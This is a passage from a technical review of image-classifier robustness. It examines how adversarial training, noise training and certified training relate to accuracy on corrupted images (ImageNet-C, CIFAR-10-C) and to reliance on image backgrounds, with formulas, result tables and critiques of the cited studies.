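Ford and colleagues based the case for a link on a calculation about Gaussian noise. Suppose that all of a network's mistakes near a picture lie beyond a flat boundary at distance $d$. Noise can carry the picture across only by pushing it towards the boundary, and the push in that one direction follows a bell curve with the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$. The share $\mu$ of noisy copies that the network gets wrong therefore fixes the distance:

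$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error is at a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\mu$ is the error rate under that noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal. With noise of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the inverse normal is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The certified radius in randomized smoothing has the same formula, with $p=1-\mu$, because a flat boundary is the worst case in its proof.

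For a CIFAR-10 image, noise of 0.1 typically has an l2 norm of 5.54. If a network with a flat boundary fails on only one in a hundred random changes of that size, its nearest error must be about 0.23 from the image, or 1/24 of the noise's typical norm. If the image had three pixel values instead of 3,072, the noise would typically measure 0.17, less than the distance to the error. On this account, adversarial perturbations are small because images have so many pixels, and we don't need an odd feature of the network to explain them.

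According to the formula, the error rate in the same noise would have to fall from one in a hundred to about three in ten million to move the nearest error out to 0.5, the usual l2 budget for attacks on CIFAR-10.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula holds for trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They tested networks with ordinary training and with noise training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most images came close to the predicted relationship. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise level that the network tolerated and the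 distance to the nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

One of their examples also shows that when the formula uses the error rate for a single wrong label, it can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could use any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur.

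The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. If a classifier misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With 1% error and $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half are within 0.23 of an error. However, the theorem applies to the noisy copies, so the clean picture could still be far from any error.

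Ford and colleagues also used the link to check defences. A defence that moves errors farther from the input images should do better in random noise, while one that only makes gradients uninformative need not. They found that tests on corrupted images distinguished the two kinds of defence.

The calculation covers only Gaussian noise. Fog doesn't change each pixel independently at random, so the error rate in noise doesn't determine the error rate in fog.

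### Equal averages, opposite effects

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five broad ImageNet classes with 10,000 images each. Some networks had adversarial training, with budgets of up to about 13/255, and one was trained on ten ordinary kinds of change, such as blur and rotation. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on the changed images by its accuracy on clean images.

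| Change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Covered patches | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training changed the scores on individual corruptions but not the average. Laugros and colleagues trained networks with four different attacks, and all four networks gained on noise and blur and lost on contrast and brightness. The average stayed the same because their list has only one kind of noise and one kind of blur. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, so the same networks would probably have had a better average there.

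The evidence for independence is stronger in the other direction. The network trained on all ten changes averaged 0.97 on them but scored 0.01 under PGD, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network.

### Fine detail and broad shading

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked for a common feature in the frequencies of the corruptions on which classifiers improve. The Fourier transform describes any picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and colour. High-frequency waves vary from pixel to pixel and make up fine texture and sharp edges.

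Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high-frequency content than a photograph does. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, while fog and loss of contrast mainly change low ones.

Yin and colleagues made Fourier heat maps of networks' weaknesses by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an l2 norm of 4, and recording the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training each made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. In another test, with noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either other network. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision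 Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with similar findings, also from 2019.

Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, it lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast reduction from 85.7% to 55.3%.

A likely reason is that photographs have little content at high frequencies, so an attacker can overwrite much of it with small changes. A network trained against such attacks learns to rely instead on broad shading, which fog and loss of contrast damage. An experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this explanation. When they filtered out high frequencies from images before passing them to a network, accuracy improved on noise and blur but fell on fog and contrast, much as with adversarial training.

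They also measured how much of each corruption's energy lies at high frequencies. If $C(X)$ is the corrupted version of an image $X$, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies, this share is

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training tended to help more when a larger share of a corruption's energy was at high frequencies, but it reduced accuracy on low-frequency corruptions such as fog and contrast. AutoAugment, which alters training images in many different ways, largely avoided this trade-off and improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

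The frequency of a corruption helps predict how adversarial training will affect a network's accuracy on it, but training on noise with the same frequencies isn't enough to make the network robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency "fog noise" they made to match the typical strength of real fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in fog fell at every severity, including a drop from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. The noise matched the strength of the waves in fog but not the way they combine into patches of mist.

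### Results on ImageNet-C

Ford and colleagues could not test adversarial training on ImageNet because nobody had released a suitably robust network. A year later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues tested two adversarially trained networks in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) and found that both did worse on ImageNet-C than ordinary networks. They also trained a ResNet-50 further on ordinary photographs, half of them with added Gaussian noise of 0.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three versions of ResNet-50, averaged over the five severities.

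| | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.2 | 60.5 | 75.3 |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 | 29.1 | 49.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 58 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 47 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 | 62 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 44 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 39 |

Fog and contrast are again the worst cases for adversarial training. The accuracy of the other network, a ResNet-152, fell from 49.1% to 4.6% in fog. The ResNet-50 became more accurate on pixelated and JPEG-compressed images, as the frequency account predicts, but less accurate on images with Gaussian noise or defocus blur. Lower clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the drop in noise, because accuracy in noise also fell as a share of clean accuracy, from 0.39 to 0.34. On full ImageNet, adversarial training can fail even on Gaussian noise,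 the corruption for which Ford and colleagues had the best argument.

The overall result looks worse in absolute accuracy than relative to clean accuracy. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by ten points, but its ratio to clean accuracy fell only from 0.52 to 0.48. Hesse and colleagues found a similarly small fall with that kind of relative score.

With noise training, the network gained ten points on the full test and almost five on the 12 corruptions other than noise, while its results on fog and contrast barely changed. This suggests that a network can become robust to noise without getting worse on fog. Rusak and colleagues also introduced ANT, whose main version makes the learned noise independent from pixel to pixel. They contrast this with ordinary adversarial training, which allows highly correlated patterns.

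Noise training also gave a little protection against attacks, as Ford and colleagues would expect. With an l-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step between pixel values in an 8-bit image, it raised accuracy under attack from 18.1% to 28.1%. The adversarially trained network had 58.5% accuracy at the same budget.

### Smaller attack budgets

Rusak and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to resist attacks but not tuned for corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that whether such training helps against corruptions depends on the size of the perturbation budget. With a suitable budget, adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and from 100 ImageNet classes. It also improved calibration, the match between a network's stated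 confidence and how often it is right. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, describe the helpful budgets as smaller ones.

The best attack size for training against corruptions may therefore differ from the best one for security. Mild attacks can serve as another form of data augmentation, but the resulting network may not resist the larger attacks used on a leaderboard. Kireev and colleagues also replaced the usual norm with a learned measure of how similar two images look, and used an approximation to keep training fast. The gains in corruption robustness added to those from AugMix, ANT and other augmentation methods.

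They explain that attacks can work better than plain Gaussian noise because a network may adapt to the exact noise level used in training and do badly at others. But Rusak and colleagues got 47.1% accuracy on the corruptions other than noise by training with one well-chosen noise level, and 45.2% by mixing several levels. They left half of each training batch clean, which may have kept their network from adapting too closely to one level.

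The number of classes may matter too. Rusak and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 100 ImageNet classes in which adversarial training helped with stretching and JPEG compression. Their adversarially trained ResNet-152, which was trained on all 1,000 classes, did slightly worse than an ordinary one on both. Kireev and colleagues also got their favourable results with ten or 100 classes, so those results don't show that a smaller budget would reverse the losses on full ImageNet.

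### Certified radii on corrupted images

A smoothed classifier can issue a valid certificate for a foggy picture, but the radius may be much smaller than for a clear one. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured this with the average certified radius. For test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it is

$$\text{ACR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=y_i]$$

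The last factor is 1 if the smoothed classifier $g$ gives the right label and 0 otherwise, so a certificate for a wrong label counts as zero. A classifier that is right on two of four images, with radii of 0.8 and 0.4, has an average certified radius of 0.3. Four correct images with radii of 0.3 would give the same score, so a few large certificates and many small ones can produce the same average.

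With noise of 0.5, Nandy and colleagues report a certified radius of 0.035 for smoothing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.494 for smoothing one trained on noisy images. Sun and colleagues used noise of 0.25 and 100,000 copies per image, so no radius in their CIFAR-10 tests could exceed about 0.95.

They compared three ways of training the base classifier. The first, from Cohen and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the training images. SmoothAdv combines that noise with adversarial training, and MACER combines it with a loss term that rewards larger certified radii. Sun and colleagues divided the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C by frequency:

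- High: the three noises, pixelation and JPEG compression.
- Middle: the four blurs and elastic stretching.
- Low: brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast.

The table gives the average certified radius over all five severities, with contrast also shown separately.

| Training | Clean | High | Middle | Low | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.137 |
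| SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.479 | 0.427 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| MACER | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.436 | 0.344 | 0.185 |

High-frequency corruptions lowered the average certified radius by 6 to 8%, and low-frequency ones lowered it by 35 to 37%. At the highest severity, the largest drop was about 55%. SmoothAdv and MACER still beat plain noise training on each of the 15 corruptions, so training for a larger certified radius on clean images also gave a larger one on corrupted images.

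A Fourier test gave the same pattern without relying on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Sun and colleagues added single waves with an l2 norm of 4 to 200 images and calculated the average certified radius at each frequency. For all three methods, the average radius stayed below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies and was much higher at high frequencies.

Sun and colleagues blame the training methods for the drop. They reason that the pictures weren't too hard to classify, because the best uncertified networks kept high accuracy on all three groups of corruptions. But those networks were tested on the corrupted pictures without extra noise, while smoothing adds noise to a picture that has already faded. At half the contrast, noise of 0.25 hides as much as noise of 0.5 does at full contrast. Part of the drop would therefore affect any classifier smoothed with a fixed noise level, however well it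 was trained. Sun and colleagues also don't report how often the smoothed classifiers gave the right label, so the drop could come from more mistakes or from smaller certificates.

### FourierMix

Their proposed remedy, FourierMix, varies the training images at every frequency:

1. Convert the image into waves with the Fourier transform.
2. Multiply the strength of each wave by a random factor, for example between 0.8 and 1.2, and shift its position by a limited random amount.
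3. Convert the waves back into a picture and blend it with a version of the original that has undergone a random geometric change, such as a rotation.
4. Repeat this to get three pictures, then blend them with one another and with the original.

The change to each wave is proportional to its strength, so low and high frequencies change by similar proportions. Gaussian noise, by contrast, adds the same amount at every frequency, so it mostly alters the faint high frequencies. During training, a consistency term also penalises the network when its predictions differ between noisy or altered versions of the same image.

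The consistency term can be used without FourierMix, so the table includes that combination. The ImageNet tests used noise of 0.5, so their radii aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Training | Clean | High | Middle | Low | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.363 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise, consistency | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 | 0.439 |
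| CIFAR-10 | FourierMix only | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.326 | 0.388 |
| CIFAR-10 | FourierMix, consistency | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 | 0.460 |
| ImageNet | Noise only | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 | 0.256 |
| ImageNet | Noise, consistency | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.395 |
| ImageNet | FourierMix, consistency | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 | 0.397 |

The full method improves on plain noise training by about 27% on CIFAR-10-C and 55% on ImageNet-C. Most of this gain comes from the consistency term, which without FourierMix gives 0.076 of the 0.097 gain on CIFAR-10-C and 0.139 of the 0.141 gain on ImageNet-C. FourierMix also helps at low frequencies and on ImageNet-C-bar, where it raises the average from 0.395 to 0.411.

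On ImageNet, fog removes almost all of the certified guarantee, even with the full method. The average certified radius fell from 0.600 on clean photographs to 0.013 in fog with plain noise training, and from 0.750 to 0.039 with the full method. Sun and colleagues also tried adjusting a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network to each corruption with 500 corrupted images, but this slightly lowered the average radius.

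### Certified training on digits and small photographs

Training for bound propagation shrinks the box of possible outputs instead of adding noise. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared six such methods with ordinary and adversarial training on the same seven-layer network. It tested corruption robustness on MNIST-C, which applies 15 changes to handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10-C. The score is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean images.

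On MNIST-C, certified training beat ordinary training on most corruptions but failed on brightness, as did adversarial training. Certified training did better than adversarial training on digits reduced to their outlines but worse on digits with a stripe across them. The methods with the highest certified accuracy weren't consistently the best on corrupted digits, and the size of the training budget mattered little for most corruptions.

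On CIFAR-10-C, both kinds of training helped with noise, blur and pixelation, but ordinary training held up better under changes in brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues argue that both kinds of training make the network stable close to each image, but that a change in brightness or contrast moves the whole picture out of that region.

The simple digit classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white would also fail when images were brightened enough for the background to round to white. Mao and colleagues didn't test whether their networks worked this way.

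Dividing by clean accuracy makes little difference on MNIST, where certified networks lose only about a point of clean accuracy, but it matters much more on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255, the best certified network had 54.3% clean accuracy, compared with 91.3% for ordinary training. Even if corruption didn't lower the certified network's accuracy, an ordinary network that kept 60% of its clean accuracy would classify more corrupted images correctly. A better normalized score on CIFAR-10-C therefore doesn't mean that the certified network makes fewer mistakes.

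Rusak and colleagues had also tested a certified network on MNIST-C, with a less favourable result. Its average accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 74.3% for the same design with ordinary training. Brightness was again a weak point, where accuracy fell from 34% to 11%, but accuracy on outlines rose from 63% to 68%. Certified training has improved since this network was made in 2018, which may explain why the overall results differ.

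Researchers can train and certify dozens of networks on small datasets, which helps show which corruptions a training method makes networks more or less robust to. The losses on brightness, contrast or fog are unlikely to be specific to one dataset, because they recur on digits, small photographs and ImageNet with several training methods. The gains on noise are less certain, because they appeared on CIFAR-10 but not in the adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

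The size of an effect on digits is a poor guide to larger problems, because a network's design can matter more than its training. Rusak and colleagues tested two ordinary digit networks with clean accuracies of 98.8% and 99.1%. On MNIST-C, the first averaged 74.3% and the second 86.9%. That 12.6-point gap is more than twice the gap between the certified network and its ordinary counterpart.

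## Does adversarial training make a model depend more on the background?

Moayeri and colleagues argued that adversarial training often makes a network rely more on the background. An attacker has more to change when a network uses the background as well as the object, so adversarial training can reward the network for using both. Several papers have blamed spurious features for networks' vulnerability to attacks, which would instead suggest that a network trained to resist attacks relies more on the object.

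### Two features that predict equally well

Suppose a classifier takes only two numbers as input, one for how bird-like the object is and one for how much water surrounds it. Both are 1 for a gull on a lake and −1 for a truck on a street. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and outputs "bird" if the total is positive. If every bird in the training set is on water, the weights (1, 0), which ignore the water, and (½, ½), which use both features, give the gull the same score of 1.

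An attacker with an l2 budget of $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon$ times the l2 length of the weights. This length is 1 for (1, 0) but only 0.71 for (½, ½), where the attacker has to split the budget between two features. With a budget of 1.2, the attack lowers the first classifier's score to −0.2, which is a wrong answer, but the second's only to 0.15. However, the second classifier does worse when the gull is in a street and the water feature is −1. Its score is then 0, which favors neither class, while the first classifier's score is still 1.

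Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can change both features by $\varepsilon$ at once. The damage is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight no longer helps.

The incentive to rely on the spurious feature returns if that feature has a larger scale than the bird feature. Suppose the water feature is 3 for a lake and −3 for a street. A classifier that puts a weight of ⅓ on the water alone gives a gull on a lake a score of 1, and an l-infinity attack lowers that score by only a third as much as it would with a weight of 1. The same classifier gives a gull in a street a score of −1, which is wrong even without an attack. If the bird feature has the larger scale, the incentive is to rely on the bird instead.

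### The loss formula

Moayeri and colleagues worked this out for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$ with weights $\theta$. The true $Y$ is a weighted sum of the core features plus random noise. They proved that the average squared error under the worst attack is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big]=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2$$

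Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the average squared error without an attack, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$. When the attack budget is zero, the right-hand side is $\sigma_\theta^2$. Otherwise, the loss also grows with the length of the weights in a second norm, $q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For an l2 attack, this is the l2 length. For l-infinity, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for l1, which limits the total change over all features, it is the largest absolute value of any weight.

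In the two-feature example, with noise of 0.1 and an l2 budget of 0.5, the loss is 0.34 for the weights (1, 0) and 0.19 for (½, ½). Under an l-infinity budget of 0.5, the loss is 0.34 for both.

Relying on the water doesn't raise the ordinary error in that example because the water always matches the label. Usually the match is imperfect, so putting weight on a spurious feature does raise the ordinary error, and the best weights balance that error against robustness. Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for two core and three spurious features. Under l1 and l2 attacks, the share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with the attack budget. Under l-infinity attacks, the model didn't rely on the spurious features until the researchers increased their scale. When the researchers then broke the correlation between the spurious features and the label, performance fell more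 for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

The proof assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian, that training data are unlimited, and that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. The last assumption is reasonable for a bird and its background, but not for a bird's shape and colour. A deep network also differs from this setting because the attacker changes pixels and nobody knows the scale of the "water" feature inside the network. The formula gives a reason to expect more reliance on the background, but only experiments can show whether this happens in real networks.

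### Twenty adversarially trained ResNets

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 published networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. Ten were ResNet-18s and ten were ResNet-50s, with one of each design for each of five l2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five l-infinity budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255). They compared each network with an ordinary network of the same design.

| Test | l2 training | l-infinity training |
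|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: larger background gap than the ordinary network | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds: larger gap between majority and minority groups | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10: sensitivity to noise on the object, relative to the background | lower | lower |
| Salient ImageNet: sensitivity to noise on core regions, relative to the rest | lower | not lower |

The gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds grew almost steadily with the attack budget. The ResNet-50 with the largest l2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when random-class backgrounds replaced same-class ones, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. These are relative drops, not background gaps in percentage points. The ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues tested had a relative drop of 7.3%, which suggests that the drop can vary by a couple of points between ordinary networks or test procedures, much less than the rise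 from 9.7% to 18.9%. But all 20 comparisons depend on two ordinary networks, so counts such as "5 of 10" could easily change with a different pair.

For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept the networks' features fixed and trained only a final layer, so the result shows which features were easiest to use after adversarial training. One possible explanation is the spreading of weight described by the formula. Another is that adversarially trained networks rely less on fine texture and more on broad shading, and a lake is easier to recognise from broad shading than a bird's plumage is. The Waterbirds test can't distinguish between these explanations.

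Conversely, a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green, with the colour matching the class for up to 95% of the images, and trained networks on them in the ordinary way. On test images with the same tints, a stronger correlation raised clean accuracy, and it raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much, because a small perturbation can't undo a strong tint. In a similar experiment with ImageNet-9, backgrounds that matched the class helped networks more under attack than on clean images in nearly all cases.

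### Could lower clean accuracy explain the results?

Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate, and less accurate networks tend to have larger background gaps. The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% drop has a clean accuracy of 56.1%, down from 75.8% with ordinary training. AlexNet, with ordinary training and a clean accuracy of 56.5%, had a background gap of 22.0 points in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. The ResNet-50's drop is 18.9% of an accuracy below 100%, so its gap can't be more than 18.9 points. The ResNet-50 therefore depends on the background no more than AlexNet, an ordinary network of about the same accuracy, though AlexNet is a much older design.

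Clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the norms, however. Each l2 network in the experiment has an l-infinity counterpart with similar clean accuracy. For the largest budgets, the two ResNet-50s scored 56.1% and 54.5%. The l2 networks still had larger gaps more often, as the theory predicts. This comparison is better evidence for the theory than the comparison with ordinary networks.

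Moayeri and colleagues tried to correct for clean accuracy by dividing accuracy on altered or unusual images by accuracy on ImageNet. Adversarial training left this ratio about the same for ImageNet-C, where corruption affects both the object and the background, but lowered it for ObjectNet, where familiar objects appear in unfamiliar settings. They concluded that adversarial training does extra harm only when a distribution shift breaks spurious correlations.

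Both halves of that contrast are weaker than they look. The ImageNet-C figures cover noise, blur and digital corruptions but leave out weather corruptions such as fog, which is among the corruptions that harm adversarially trained networks most. For ObjectNet, the ratio rises with clean accuracy among networks trained without adversarial examples. In the results of *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), it is 0.15 for VGG13, 0.26 for ResNet-152 and 0.32 for ConvNeXt-L. An adversarially trained network would therefore have a lower ratio simply because its clean accuracy is lower.

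A better check compares each adversarially trained network with an ordinary one of similar clean accuracy. The table makes this comparison using percentages from the same study. Its adversarially trained networks include large, modern designs.

| Design | Ordinary: clean / ObjectNet | Adversarial training: clean / ObjectNet | Ordinary network of similar accuracy: clean / ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
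| ResNet-152 | 78.2 / 20.0 | 72.4 / 13.0 | VGG19: 72.2 / 13.4 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 / 13.2 | 73.4 / 12.7 | ViT-S: 74.4 / 13.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2 / 25.3 | 76.1 / 15.8 | ResNet-50: 75.9 / 17.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 / 27.1 | 78.1 / 17.7 | ResNet-152: 78.2 / 20.0 |

Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's ObjectNet score by 9.4 points, but the new score is only 2.3 points below that of an equally accurate ordinary network. For ResNet-152 and ViT-B, this gap is close to zero. Ordinary networks of similar accuracy can differ by more than 2.3 points. ResNet-50 and ViT-B, for example, are 4.7 points apart.

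Even the remaining 2.3 points may have little to do with backgrounds, because ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation. Adversarial training reduced ConvNeXt-L's accuracy by a relative 42% on ImageNet-V, a test of unusual viewpoints, and by 35% on ObjectNet. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* attributes such losses to changes like viewpoint and uncommon objects.

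### Why l-infinity results conflict

The theory of Moayeri and colleagues explains why l-infinity training might leave reliance on the background unchanged, but they point out that it doesn't explain why the background gap was sometimes smaller than in an ordinary network. They conjecture that results differed between RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet because of scale. RIVAL10 has ten broad classes with very different backgrounds, so an attacker has to change a background a lot to make it resemble that of another class. With 1,000 classes, a small change may be enough to make the background fit some other class.

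In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which l-infinity training should reduce reliance on a spurious feature. They describe each feature by its separability, which measures how far apart its values for the two classes are relative to their spread. To make the mathematics manageable, they replace adversarial training with a simpler procedure in which they train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to attack the data once, then train a second classifier on the attacked data.

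Suppose the core feature is centred on 2 for birds and −2 for trucks, and the spurious feature, when it matches the label, is centred on 1 for birds and −1 for trucks, with the same spread. An l-infinity attack of size 0.5 moves both features 0.5 towards the wrong class. This removes a quarter of the core feature's signal but half of the spurious feature's, so adversarial training should make the classifier rely more on the core feature. If the spurious feature is the more separable one, adversarial training should instead make the classifier rely more on the spurious feature.

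The strength of the correlation also matters. Wang and colleagues calculated that l-infinity attacks improved accuracy on balanced test data over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate. When it was very strong, the attacks improved accuracy only if the core feature was easier to separate, and otherwise reduced it. Attacks under l2 did not consistently improve accuracy. Experiments with standard adversarial training followed the same pattern, but only with a linear classifier and two artificial features. Wang and colleagues note that separability is hard to measure in real images, so nobody can yet use the result to predict whether a particular network will rely more or less on backgrounds.

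### Photographs with and without spurious cues

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) uses unedited photographs. It ranks the images of each class by how strongly they show the class's spurious cues, such as flowers around a monarch butterfly. For each of 357 ImageNet classes, it then compares accuracy on the ten images with the strongest cues and the ten with the weakest.

All 89 networks tested did worse without the cues, by roughly 10 to 30%. Accuracy with the cues closely predicted accuracy without them, but adversarially trained networks did worse without the cues than this trend predicted. This is stronger evidence than the ObjectNet ratio because the trend comes from the tested networks and accounts for their accuracy.

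The ranking may be biased toward cues that l2 adversarially trained networks detect especially well, because it relies on the internal features of one such network, a ResNet-50. The training method also matters less than the class. The gap's variance was 3.1 times as large between classes as between networks, probably because all the networks learned from much the same images. Retraining only the final layer on the 100 images per class with the weakest cues brought the gap below 5% and reduced clean accuracy by 1 to 3%. This worked on five networks trained in various ways, including adversarially.

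*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) goes further by testing networks on photographs that show a spurious feature without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Its test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. For hummingbirds, the score is the chance that a network gives "hummingbird" a higher probability for a photograph of a real hummingbird than for one of an empty feeder. The scores are averaged over the 100 classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.851.

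The first adversarially trained network scored badly partly because the researchers used its features to find candidate photographs, and it was one of four networks whose mistakes decided which photographs to keep. The second had no part in the selection but did almost as badly. However, its clean accuracy was 57.9%, against 81.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50, and more accurate networks generally scored higher on this test. None of the ordinary networks in the comparison was nearly as inaccurate, so the effect of adversarial training can't be separated from that of low accuracy.

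### Other architectures and newer networks

Noise tests in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* and by Singla and colleagues showed the first signs of the effect. These studies share authors with the later theory, so they are not independent confirmation. Moayeri and colleagues also extended their experiments to 15 adversarially trained networks of six more designs. A Wide ResNet-50 with the largest l2 budget had a background gap 50% larger than its normally trained counterpart's. The other five designs, each tested with an l2 budget of 3, showed the same effect, but their clean accuracy was 10 to 21 points lower than without adversarial training.

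Newer results are less clear. In the 11 matched pairs that Hesse and colleagues compared, adversarial training made no detectable difference to reliance on the object. *ObjectCompose* redraws backgrounds with an image generator and reports that adversarially trained ResNets lose considerable accuracy on the new images. When the generator is set up to produce backgrounds that mislead the network, training with a larger attack budget helps. The effect of adversarial training therefore depends on whether a background is merely unusual or made to mislead the network.

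Most large robust networks, including the ConvNeXt and Swin networks on RobustBench, were trained against l-infinity attacks. The theory predicts that this training increases background reliance little or not at all if spurious and core features have similar scales, so good background robustness in these networks wouldn't contradict the l2 findings. A direct test would compare large networks trained against l2 attacks with ordinary networks of the same clean accuracy.

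### Certified models

There appear to be no published tests of certified models on ImageNet-9, Waterbirds or similar datasets, so it is unknown whether certification increases reliance on the background. The two-feature example suggests that it could. For a linear classifier, the certified l2 radius is the score divided by the l2 length of the weights. The gull on the lake has a radius of 1 with the weights (1, 0) and 1.41 with (½, ½), so using the water increases the certified radius by 41%. When the gull is in the street, the first classifier still has a radius of 1, but the second has no certificate.

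Randomized smoothing gives the same radii, because the noisy score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the length of the weight vector, and $\sigma$ cancels in the formula of Cohen and colleagues. Training on noisy images, the usual preparation for smoothing, also favours weights spread over several features, because in the linear regression model the noise adds $\sigma^2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the average squared error. Certificates for l-infinity attacks don't favour spreading the weights when the features have equal scales.

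Researchers could test whether a smoothed classifier relies on the background by running it on the same-class and random-class images of ImageNet-9. Certified accuracy on ordinary test images would not reveal this reliance, because most of their backgrounds match the label. Researchers would also have to allow for the noise added to the images, which hides a gull's plumage more than the broad colours of a lake and so makes it more reasonable to use the background. Showing people the same noisy images would help show how much reliance on the background is justified.

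## Across many models, do the kinds of robustness rise together?

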